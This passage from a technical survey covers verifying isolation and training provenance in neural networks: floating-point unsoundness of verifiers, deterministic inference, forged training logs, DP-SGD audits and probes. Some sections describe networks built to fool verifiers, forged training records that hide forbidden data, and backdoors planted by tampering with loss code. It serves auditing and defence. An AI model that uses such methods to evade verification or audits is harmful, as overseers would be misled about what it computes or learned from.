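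The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are also much simpler than the models people use. They have two or three layers and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation scales signals by fixed constants, whereas layer normalisation divides them by a quantity computed from the current input. The benchmark therefore leaves out the kind of operation that earlier broke the isolation of the two branches.

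The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of it because its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples. An unsound verifier could therefore score 200 undetected. ACT's 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks are another reason to wait for independent confirmation.

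Verifying isolation in a language model would be much harder. The query would compare two runs with the same public text and any two secret texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token secrets. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi et al., 2026) points out that a sound verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try every sequence in the worst case.

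A verifier that can read the weights can bound the results for a whole region of token vectors at once instead of trying each text separately. However, existing tests use small regions. The VNN-COMP problems change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, and Liu and colleagues move the vectors of selected words by a small distance, which might cover some synonyms. A secret could be any text, so the region would have to include every word in every position, and bounds over that region are likely to be too loose to prove anything.

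Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that would be easier to analyse. Their reduction covers a one-layer transformer, and the automaton only approximates the original. To build it, they need a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a maximum length of two tokens would require about 2.5 billion rows.

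## Whether a proof covers the deployed program

For the network y = 100 ReLU(a + 0.02b), a verifier can prove that B's input never moves A's output by more than 4. The proof is correct for exact real-number arithmetic, but the program that runs only approximates it and can exceed the limit. With a = 0.3 and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the program returns about 32.000004 when b = 1 and 28 when b = −1, a difference of slightly more than 4.

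### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, as a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of two. The 64-bit format has room for 53 binary digits, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ it can represent only even whole numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this limit to show that the order of operations matters:

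(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Both sums equal 1 in real arithmetic. In the first, the computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, so the 1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1.

Every neuron adds up a list of products, so the same thing can happen in any layer. Graphics processors split a long sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on the hardware, the software library and often the number of requests in the batch. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX files lack these details, so a checker can't determine the order of addition from the computation graph.

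### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues write f(x; θ) for the ideal network and r(x; θ, E) for its deployment in an environment E. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. Because the order can vary from run to run, r is the set of all outputs that the program might produce. They arrange each property so that it holds when the output is at least zero. A verifier is theoretically sound if its proofs guarantee that

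f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x in the stated set.

It is practically sound if they guarantee that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; θ, E) and every x in the stated set that E can represent.

A verifier can account for its own rounding and still be only theoretically sound. Suppose it uses intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. If it computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, it gets the range 1 to 1, which is correct for the ideal network. But a program that does the same sum in a different order, as (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, returns 0, which is outside that range. If the verifier had used the program's order, its range would have been 0 to 2, which covers both answers.

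Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Interval bounds always cover the program's smallest or largest result if the verifier adds the numbers in the order that produces that result. When the program may use any order, however, for some inputs a badly chosen order makes the verifier's range miss a possible output. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the right order, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Zonotopes and bound propagation have the same problem.

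They also showed that someone can build a network to behave differently in different environments. They altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that, in one case, when run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, it got 98.11% of test images right in batches of ten but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. One of the verifiers was β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on.

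| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| A change between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers | 0 of 10 |
| A change of order, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| A change of order, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| A change of order, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

The researchers attribute the four successes in the third row to luck, for example because a tool happened to use wider ranges. The tests were demanding because the verifiers had no information about where the networks would run. The behaviour in the last row appeared in none of the eight environments tried. The results are weak evidence of how often an honestly trained network would fail this way. They matter most to anyone using a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

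In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that rounding can invalidate a proof. They dimmed images until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the classification. They then searched among those small changes and found some that did alter the classification when the network ran in PyTorch. PyTorch has several ways of computing the same layer, and each rounds differently, so each needed its own search.

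Jia and Rinard mainly criticised verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic inaccurately. The 2025 result also covers tools such as DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose designers accounted for rounding. Szász and colleagues add that the earlier attack works only if the verifier and the program use different precision, whereas changing the order of operations can defeat a verifier that uses the same precision as the program. The earlier failures were also confined to inputs near a decision boundary, but a network built to fail this way can change its answer on almost every input.

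### Certificates that allow for rounding

One solution is to calculate how far rounding could move the output and require the proof to have at least that much to spare. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for classifiers. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's output can change. If m is the top class's lead over another class, moving the input by a distance of up to ε reduces m by at most Lε. The classification is therefore safe within that distance when

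m > Lε.

Murray first tested a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. After Murray tampered with the digit classifier's parameters, 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard distance were false, as were 7.9% of those for a similarly altered photo classifier. The altered networks were almost as accurate as before. Exact arithmetic in the certifier could not prevent these errors, because they came from rounding in the network's own program.

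Murray's replacement check is

m̂ > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

where m̂ is the lead that the program actually computes. E₁ limits the effect of rounding at the certified input, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. The check needs both because L applies only to the ideal network. The argument goes from the program to the ideal network at the certified input, moves up to ε away, and then returns to the program.

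The error terms rest on a standard result about sums. Adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most

γ Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1,

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In the 64-bit format u is 2⁻⁵³, so the limit for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is about 4. The true answer of 1 widens to a range from −3 to 5, which includes the results of both orders. To extend this to a whole network, Murray takes the error entering each layer, multiplies it by roughly the most the layer can stretch it, and adds the layer's own rounding.

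The cost is that the check certifies fewer inputs:

| Task (32-bit arithmetic) | Ideal network | Worst-case rounding | Measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, some of the error was measured using a 64-bit run of the network instead of assuming the worst case. The large loss on photos comes mainly from the task, because the inputs are very large compared with the changes the certificate allows. A network with the same architecture that reads handwritten characters lost only 1.16 percentage points.

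The method certified nothing at 16-bit precision. For a sum of 1,000 numbers, γ is about 0.006% in the 32-bit format but 63% in the 16-bit format Murray tested. This is a serious obstacle for language models, which often run in 16-bit formats. Many chips add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which would reduce the error. Murray leaves those chips to future work, along with fused operations, which combine several steps into one. The method also assumes a dense network, activation functions that introduce no rounding, and a program that rounds every operation to the nearest value. The certifier checks separately that no number becomes too large for the format.

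The same approach works for approximate isolation. If a proof limits the difference between two ideal outputs to ε, and rounding moves each output by at most E, the program's outputs differ by at most ε + 2E. In the small network at the start, E is less than 0.00002, so the proof covers the program if the designer can accept a tolerance of 4.0001.

Verifying the program's source code would make a separate rounding bound unnecessary, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were correct on 11% of them and wrong on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

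### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. The computer adds them as integers, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in any order as long as the numbers fit. Jia and Rinard suggest fixed-point networks as a way to avoid floating-point rounding errors. Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and others in which a known limit on the rounding error allows practically sound verification.

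The designer must then verify the converted network, since it computes a different function. For example, with steps of 1/256, the weight 0.02 becomes 5/256, and the largest effect of B's input falls from 4 to about 3.9. The steps must also be small enough for accuracy while still allowing the largest values to be represented. The scale must be fixed in advance, because dynamic quantization over a whole batch would let one user's input affect another's output again.

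### Fixing the order of operations

Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment. If a program always uses the same order of operations, bound propagation can follow that order exactly and cover the program's output. Language model servers usually vary the order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor, splits its sums.

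This creates a dependence between users that the graph doesn't show. If no data path leads from the other users to user 1, that user's output is

y₁ = F(x₁, θ, s),

where s is the shape of the batch. The other users' words are absent from F, but the number of users is not. User 1 might therefore learn something about how busy the server is. The certificates of Küchler and colleagues are still correct, because they cover one fixed batch shape at a time and treat shapes as public.

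A kernel is batch-invariant if the same input gives exactly the same output bits in every batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 kernels written by AI agents and found that 19 were not batch-invariant. The study added two checks to the agents' usual process. One traces whether the batch size can affect how a kernel divides its work, and the other runs the same input in different batches. The share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their average speedup.

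*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves the property for a whole serving system. The system uses kernels and settings that are chosen in advance and don't vary with load. One machine-checked proof shows that scheduling and cached data never change a request's logical inputs. Another shows that each kernel performs the same operations on those inputs in the same order. Together they prove that a request's output bits depend only on its prompt, its random-number state and the fixed configuration. This implies non-interference between users' outputs in the executed program, though it does not cover timing. The proof assumes that the compiler and the translation between the proof's two parts are correct.

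Tests of existing systems show why a proof is useful. vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave identical results in all 296 comparisons between batches on a Llama model, but in only 193 or 242 on a Gemma model, depending on the attention kernel. Vosti gave identical results every time on both models.

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first batch-invariant kernels from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and SGLang cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% drop for an entire batch when just one request needed a fixed order. Careful engineering can evidently reduce the loss much further, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a negligible overhead for generating text. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the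 default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

### Checking that the program matches the graph

Large models run across many chips, so software rewrites the original computational graph into a distributed one, which can introduce errors. Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, check this rewriting with the tool Scalify. It applies rules for equivalent expressions to both graphs, groups the expressions that the rules show to be equal, and accepts the new graph if its output is in the same group as the original's.

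Scalify checked a model with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on an ordinary computer, whereas an earlier method takes days. It caught 17 of 19 known bugs, missing two that arose outside the graph, and found five new ones in Amazon's software. Zulkifli and colleagues describe the tool as sound but not complete, and it doesn't cover scheduling errors, numerical errors or faulty hardware.

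*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares separately written versions of the same model, such as those in Hugging Face's library and vLLM. Its tool proves some of its rules with a logic solver. When the tool cannot inspect a kernel's internals, it tests the rule on random inputs, which could miss a leak that appears only on rare inputs. Its verdict can therefore be weaker than a proof. The tool found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that developers confirmed.

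Even a perfect equivalence check over real numbers doesn't establish isolation. Such a check would allow replacing x₁ with (x₁ + x₂) − x₂. In 64-bit arithmetic with x₁ = 1, the program returns 1 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 2⁵³, so the other party's input changes the result. A designer who wants isolation therefore needs to trace the data paths again in the final graph.

Operators can also check a computation after it has run. *TAO* (2025) accepts a result if each operation is correct to within a rounding tolerance. This method keeps the original kernels and their speed, but a leak smaller than the tolerance would pass.

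### Structural claims that survive rounding

Rounding an operation's result adds no new input, so it cannot create a data path where the architecture has none. The earlier proof of isolation therefore applies to the program too, provided that the other party's data do not affect the order of operations. Limits on channel capacity that count the bits in stored numbers also still hold, because they already describe the machine's numbers.

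A mask that multiplies a signal by zero blocks every finite number, but in standard floating-point arithmetic zero times infinity gives "not a number", an error value that spreads through later calculations. If branch B overflows to infinity, it can therefore still disrupt branch A through the mask. Computing the branches with separate matrices avoids this. Rounding helps causal masks that use a very large negative number instead of −∞. In the 32-bit format, exp(x) rounds to exactly zero once x is below about −104, so a forbidden token has no influence as long as the mask keeps its score more than about 104 below the highest permitted score.

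Claims about numerical values are more fragile, even when they hold for all weights in real arithmetic. For example, the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases with x in real arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues found that in the 32-bit format it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. A network built from such functions can therefore be monotone by design and still violate monotonicity when it runs.

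## What the training record can establish

Sometimes a designer wants one module of a network to learn nothing from certain data. For example, module B may learn from a set of medical records, but module A must not. A verifier can prove what module A does with its inputs, but not which data shaped its weights. Evidence of that has to come from how training produced the weights.

### Different data, the same weights

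Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as wx and has the loss ½(wx − y)², whose gradient is (wx − y)x. If w starts at 0, the examples x = 2, y = 3 and x = 1, y = 6 both give a gradient of −6. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step on either example moves w to 0.6, so nobody can tell from the final weight which one the trainer used.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extend this argument to whole training runs. They study machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget some of its training data. One common definition counts the data as forgotten if training without them could have produced the same weights, so a model can meet the definition without changing.

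A log of every training step doesn't settle the matter either. Such a log lists the weights wᵢ and the batch of examples Bᵢ at each step. A checker repeats each step and accepts it if

‖wᵢ₊₁ − g(wᵢ, Bᵢ)‖ ≤ ε,

where g is the update rule and ε allows for rounding. To forge a log, the trainer keeps all the recorded weights and replaces the batches that contain the forbidden data. Suppose the small model trained twice on x = 2, y = 3. The second gradient, at w = 0.6, was −3.6, and x = 1, y = 4.2 gives the same value. The trainer can therefore claim to have used x = 1, y = 6 and then x = 1, y = 4.2.

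In larger models, averaging over a batch makes the training record easier to forge. Each update is an average over the b examples in a batch, and the probability that it lies at least ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² is the variance for a single example. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that probability is at most 1%. Two independent batches then give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time, so a forger can substitute one batch for the other in the record.

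The proof assumes that both versions start from the same weights and use the same update rule, that each update is an average over a batch, that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the checker tolerates some error. The strongest result also lets the trainer choose the batch size and collect as much data as necessary. It shows that forgeable datasets exist, not that every real dataset is forgeable. (A trainer who has an exact duplicate of a forbidden example needs none of these assumptions, since swapping the two changes nothing.)

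Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches that excluded a chosen example and kept the batch whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 examples per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the idea to disputes in which a company accused of training on someone's data could produce a forged log in its defence.

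### How well checkers can detect forgeries

An error of 10⁻⁶ helps a forger only if honest recomputation produces errors as large. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the rounding noise from repeating training steps on several kinds of network. Known forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a checker would catch by setting ε near the noise level. Suliman and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that finding an exact forgery made of valid examples, such as images with permitted pixel values, may be computationally infeasible.

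Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the data points whose gradients come within ε of a target fill a volume that shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If d − r = 10, halving ε makes this bound 32 times smaller.

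Dixit and colleagues conclude that forged data would look unusual enough for statistical tests to find. Their result makes an accidental match very unlikely, but it gives weaker support to this conclusion, because a forger searches for a match deliberately and a data point from a tiny set can still look ordinary.

Known forgeries are therefore easier to catch than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggests. Their main conclusion still stands: a claim that a model did not learn from certain data must be a claim about the training procedure, and an outsider must be able to audit it.

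### Masks, frozen weights and projection

A training procedure can enforce some constraints exactly. To keep certain connections at zero, the program can reapply a mask M after each update:

w ← M ⊙ (w − ηu),

where u is the optimizer's complete update and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The forbidden weights are zero after every step, for any finite u. Unlike a mask in the computation graph, this one protects the network only while the training program applies it. If someone later fine-tunes the model with another program, the connections can grow back.

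The program can keep a whole module unchanged by freezing its weights. An auditor can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the module's file from before and after training. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes, so if the hashes match, the weights are the same. The same check works for a later calibration step that is supposed to leave the weights unchanged.

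The hash has to cover everything the module stores. Batch normalisation, for instance, keeps running averages of the signals that pass through it, and these can change during training even if every weight is frozen. Even when the hashes match, the module may behave differently if other parts of the network now send it different signals.

Projection allows weights to change within limits. After each update, the program replaces the weights with the nearest values in an allowed set. If the allowed range is −0.02 to 0.02, a weight updated to 0.05 becomes 0.02. In the earlier network y = 100 ReLU(a + 0.02b), projection would also have to limit the later weight of 100. If it keeps that weight between −1 and 1, changing b from −1 to 1 can move the output by at most 0.04.

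This limit holds for every set of weights training can reach, so it doesn't need a new proof after each step. Projection can also keep further training inside the small box of weights that Wurm's guarantee covers.

A penalty gives no such assurance. Suppose the data pull a cross-weight towards 1, and the designer adds a penalty of λ|w|, so that training minimises

½(w − 1)² + λ|w|.

With λ = 0.9, the best value of w is 0.1, and with λ = 1 it is exactly 0. But if new data pull w towards 3, a penalty of λ = 1 leaves it at 2. To choose a λ that keeps w at 0, the designer would have to know in advance how strongly all future data will pull on it.

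### A frozen weight that still moves

Programmers often freeze a weight by setting its gradient to zero, which can fail because many optimizers also use gradients from earlier steps. With momentum, the update is

v ← 0.9v + gradient, then w ← w − 0.1v.

Suppose v starts at 0 and the weight receives a gradient of 0.5, so v becomes 0.5. The programmer then masks the gradient to zero. At the next step v is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the weight still moves by 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045.

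| Step after masking | Gradient | Momentum v | Movement | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.0405 | 0.0855 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3645 | 0.03645 | 0.12195 |
| Many | 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.45 |

After masking, the weight eventually moves ten times as far as it did in the first step. If the gradient of 0.5 came from data the module should no longer learn from, the module keeps learning from it.

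Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes a similar fault. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, a "frozen" weight of 2 falls to about 0.74 after 1,000 steps, even with no gradient. Decay leaves a weight of zero unchanged, but it slowly erases a module that is meant to stay the same.

One remedy is to give each module its own optimizer and leave frozen weights out of all of them, so that momentum and decay cannot change those weights. Another is to mask the complete update u instead of the gradient. Methods such as gradient routing, which uses masks to choose which data update which weights, need the same care whenever a mask changes during training. In PyTorch, the usual optimizers skip a weight that has no gradient but still process one whose gradient is zero, so two programs that look equivalent can behave differently. Comparing hashes of the frozen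 weights before and after a few steps would reveal the fault.

Separate optimizers also help with a less obvious leak. Many programs prevent very large steps by dividing all the gradients by one number whenever their combined length exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, module A's gradient is 3 and module B's is 4. The combined length is 5, so A's gradient becomes 0.6. If B's gradient were 0, A's would become 1. As in the example of the two branches, the shared divisor lets B's data affect A's weights, even if the modules share no weights, inputs or losses.

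### Differential privacy

Freezing a module stops it from learning anything at all. If it has to learn from sensitive data, differential privacy can limit how much any one example affects the result. It is the most developed certificate for the flow of information from data to weights. A randomised training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set E of possible results,

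Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

Here ε limits a ratio of probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance, such as 0.00001. With ε = 0.21 and a negligible δ, adding or removing one example can make a result at most 1.23 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is about 3,000 times. If both numbers are zero, the condition becomes a form of exact non-interference, in which the secret is one training example and the output is the trained model.

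The usual way to train under this condition is DP-SGD. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, describe each round of it:

1. Choose a random batch, including each example with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C, by dividing it by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise and use the result to update the weights.

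With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No example can then move the sum by more than 1, however unusual it is. Adding noise with a standard deviation of, say, 2 to every entry makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Each round still reveals a little, so the proof adds up the privacy losses over the whole run. The resulting ε is an upper bound for every dataset and every attack, including attacks by someone who sees the model after each round.

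The bound also covers anything later computed from the weights without using the protected data again, so further training on other data can't weaken it.

However, the bound weakens quickly for groups of examples. With δ = 0, the limit on the ratio for k examples is e^(kε), so even ε = 1 gives no useful limit for a collection of 1,000 documents. Differential privacy is much better suited to showing that one patient's record had little effect than to showing that module A learned nothing from a medical archive.

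Private training can also lower accuracy substantially. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite results from 2021 and 2022 on small photos. The best private model with ε ≈ 1 reached about 60% accuracy, and exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8, whereas models trained without privacy protection reach over 99%.

### Auditing the guarantee

An audit gives a lower bound on ε. The auditor trains some models with a chosen example, known as a canary, and others without it, and then tries to tell them apart. If the auditor correctly flags a share TPR of the models that saw the canary, and wrongly flags a share FPR of those that did not, then

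ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this formula in *Debugging Differential Privacy* to refute a published guarantee. The guarantee was for Backpropagation Clipping, a method that had reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models with one mislabelled digit added to the training data and 100,000 without it, then flagged every model that had a low loss on that digit.

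They flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the digit and 174 of those that had not, a raw ratio of about 28, whereas the claimed guarantee allowed about 1.23. After accounting for chance, they concluded with near certainty that ε was above 2.79. They didn't need so many models, since 1,000 would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The fault was in the code, which averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples and so divided each example's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The code also divided the clipping limit by 4,096 when it calculated the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise, which made the models much less accurate.

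Audits have since come to need much less computation. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a method that can detect violations before a single training run ends. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) get tighter lower bounds from one run by combining the strength of each canary's signal, where earlier methods reduced each signal to a yes-or-no guess. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports an audit that exposed a flawed variant of DP-SGD at every privacy setting tested, while an older method missed the flaw when the claimed ε was larger.

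Wang and colleagues found a fault in the usual proof. The proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but many programs then divide that sum by the batch size or its expected value. These divisors depend on the data, so dividing by them can reveal information that dividing by a fixed public number would not. If one more example raises the batch size from 9 to 10, the noise becomes 10% smaller, and an attacker who sees many weights can measure the difference. All four implementations they audited, three of them built on Meta's Opacus library, leaked more than the proof allows. The audits covered single rounds on small datasets, so they don't show how much a full run on a large model leaks.

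A low audit result is hard to interpret. Modi and colleagues report that audits of ordinary DP-SGD have come within 30% of the proven bound, which suggests that the bound is not very loose. When they added a filter that removes unusual examples during training, the proven bound stayed the same, but a broad set of audits gave lower bounds close to zero. The audits can't show whether the filtered method leaks far less than the proof allows, or whether the filter removes the canaries that the audits depend on while other examples still leak.

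Audits can also miss whole types of error. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) shows that audits catch some mistakes, such as clipping the gradient after averaging it, but would probably miss biased batch sampling.

### What an outsider needs

Anyone who didn't run the training has to establish that the record is true. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the trainer hand over the data, the code, the settings and the weights saved at regular intervals. The trainer must also commit to the random seed and the order of the data before training. This makes the record much harder to forge, because the trainer can't search for convenient batches afterwards.

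An outside auditor can rerun some of the training segments between saved checkpoints. This is likely to catch widespread cheating but not a single bad step. If the trainer falsified 100 of 1,000 segments, rerunning 10 at random would catch at least one about 65% of the time. If the trainer falsified only one, the chance would be 1%. The auditor can check exact constraints more thoroughly, because hashing a frozen module or looking for forbidden nonzero weights takes little enough compute to do at every checkpoint. These checks would still miss a weight that changed and returned to its old value between two checkpoints.

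Choi and colleagues add a test that needs no retraining. A model tends to do unusually well on data it has just seen, so at the first checkpoint after a batch, its loss on that batch should drop relative to its loss on unseen data. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their checks can add as little as 1.3% to the compute used in training. They describe the methods as heuristic and expect them to miss changes to a few data points, so a trainer could still hide a small set of forbidden documents.

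Many companies would refuse to reveal their data, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that they first submit only hashes of the record and later load the full record into a computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster would check the record against the hashes and report the result without revealing the data. A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the hashes were submitted, but a record that was false from the start would still match, so the cluster also has to check the training itself.

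Cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing the data, that each training step followed the stated rule. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies them to unlearning and includes defences against two known forging attacks. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered such proofs too slow for whole training runs.

The outsider must check the code as well as the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* that tampering with the code that computes the loss can change what a model learns without changing the architecture or the optimizer.

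Thudi and colleagues point out that a trainer could honestly run the computation on forged examples, so even with a perfect proof of computation, an auditor also needs evidence of where the examples came from. The auditor has to examine the examples' content too. A record may prove that module A never trained on a particular medical file, but the module could have learned the same facts from a news article or a summary written by another model.

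## Measuring leakage with probes and information estimates

Even if a training record doesn't show where a module's knowledge came from, an auditor can look for that knowledge in the module's signals. Auditors usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to recover the knowledge from those signals. A probe can be used on any finished network, whatever its training history, and requires no proof about the computation graph.

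### Training a probe

Suppose the signals h that leave a module should contain no information about a secret s, such as a patient's sex. The auditor takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs with a known s, and record h each time.
2. Hold back some of these pairs of h and s for testing.
3. Train a small classifier on the other pairs to predict s from h, without changing the network's weights.
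4. Measure how well the classifier predicts s on the test pairs.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which computes

q = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and q is the estimated probability that s = 1. If the probe beats chance on the test pairs by more than sampling error would explain, h contains information about s. The probe's loss gives a lower bound on how much:

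I(h; s) ≥ H(s) − average loss.

H(s) is the uncertainty about s, in bits, before anyone sees h. The loss on one pair is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer. A poor probe has a higher loss, which lowers the bound and understates the leak. Only sampling error can make the bound overstate the leak.

The evidence is therefore one-sided, since failure shows only that this probe did not find the information. For example, let h consist of two independent signals, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let s be 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The linear probe with the lowest loss gives every case a probability of 0.5 and finds no information, while a probe that multiplies the two signals gets every case right and finds the full bit.

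Later layers can also recover the bit that the linear probe missed. They need only two neurons, because ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) equals 2 when the signals match and 0 when they don't.

### Attributes that survived adversarial training

Some designers use a probe during training to remove an attribute from a network's signals. In this method, called adversarial training, the probe is a classifier known as the adversary. It learns to predict the attribute from the signals, while the network learns to make the adversary fail. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether this removes the attribute.

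The encoder turned a tweet into a vector, and a classifier used the vector to predict the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. A second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vector. A layer reversed the adversary's gradient before it reached the encoder, so each training step changed the encoder to make that attribute harder to predict. Each attribute had two equally common values, so chance accuracy was 50%.

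For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, apparently a complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors. This classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data, yet it reached 56.0%. The other combinations gave similar results:

| Main task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
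|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so luck can't explain the 56.0% accuracy. A guess that is right 56% of the time reveals only about 0.01 bits per tweet, but if the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets from one author would be right about 89% of the time.

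The adversary probably failed because the encoder only had to defeat the adversary's current weights. A new classifier can train for as long as necessary on an encoding that no longer changes. A larger adversary, a stronger penalty and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely. A probe's failure to recover an attribute is therefore much weaker evidence that the attribute is absent if the network was trained against that probe.

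### Control tasks

A powerful probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network organises its signals. If a probe predicts parts of speech, for example, it may simply memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the same two steps: give every word in the vocabulary a random label, then mark each occurrence of the word with that label. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising. Its selectivity is

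selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small multi-layer probes with similar accuracy on the real task.

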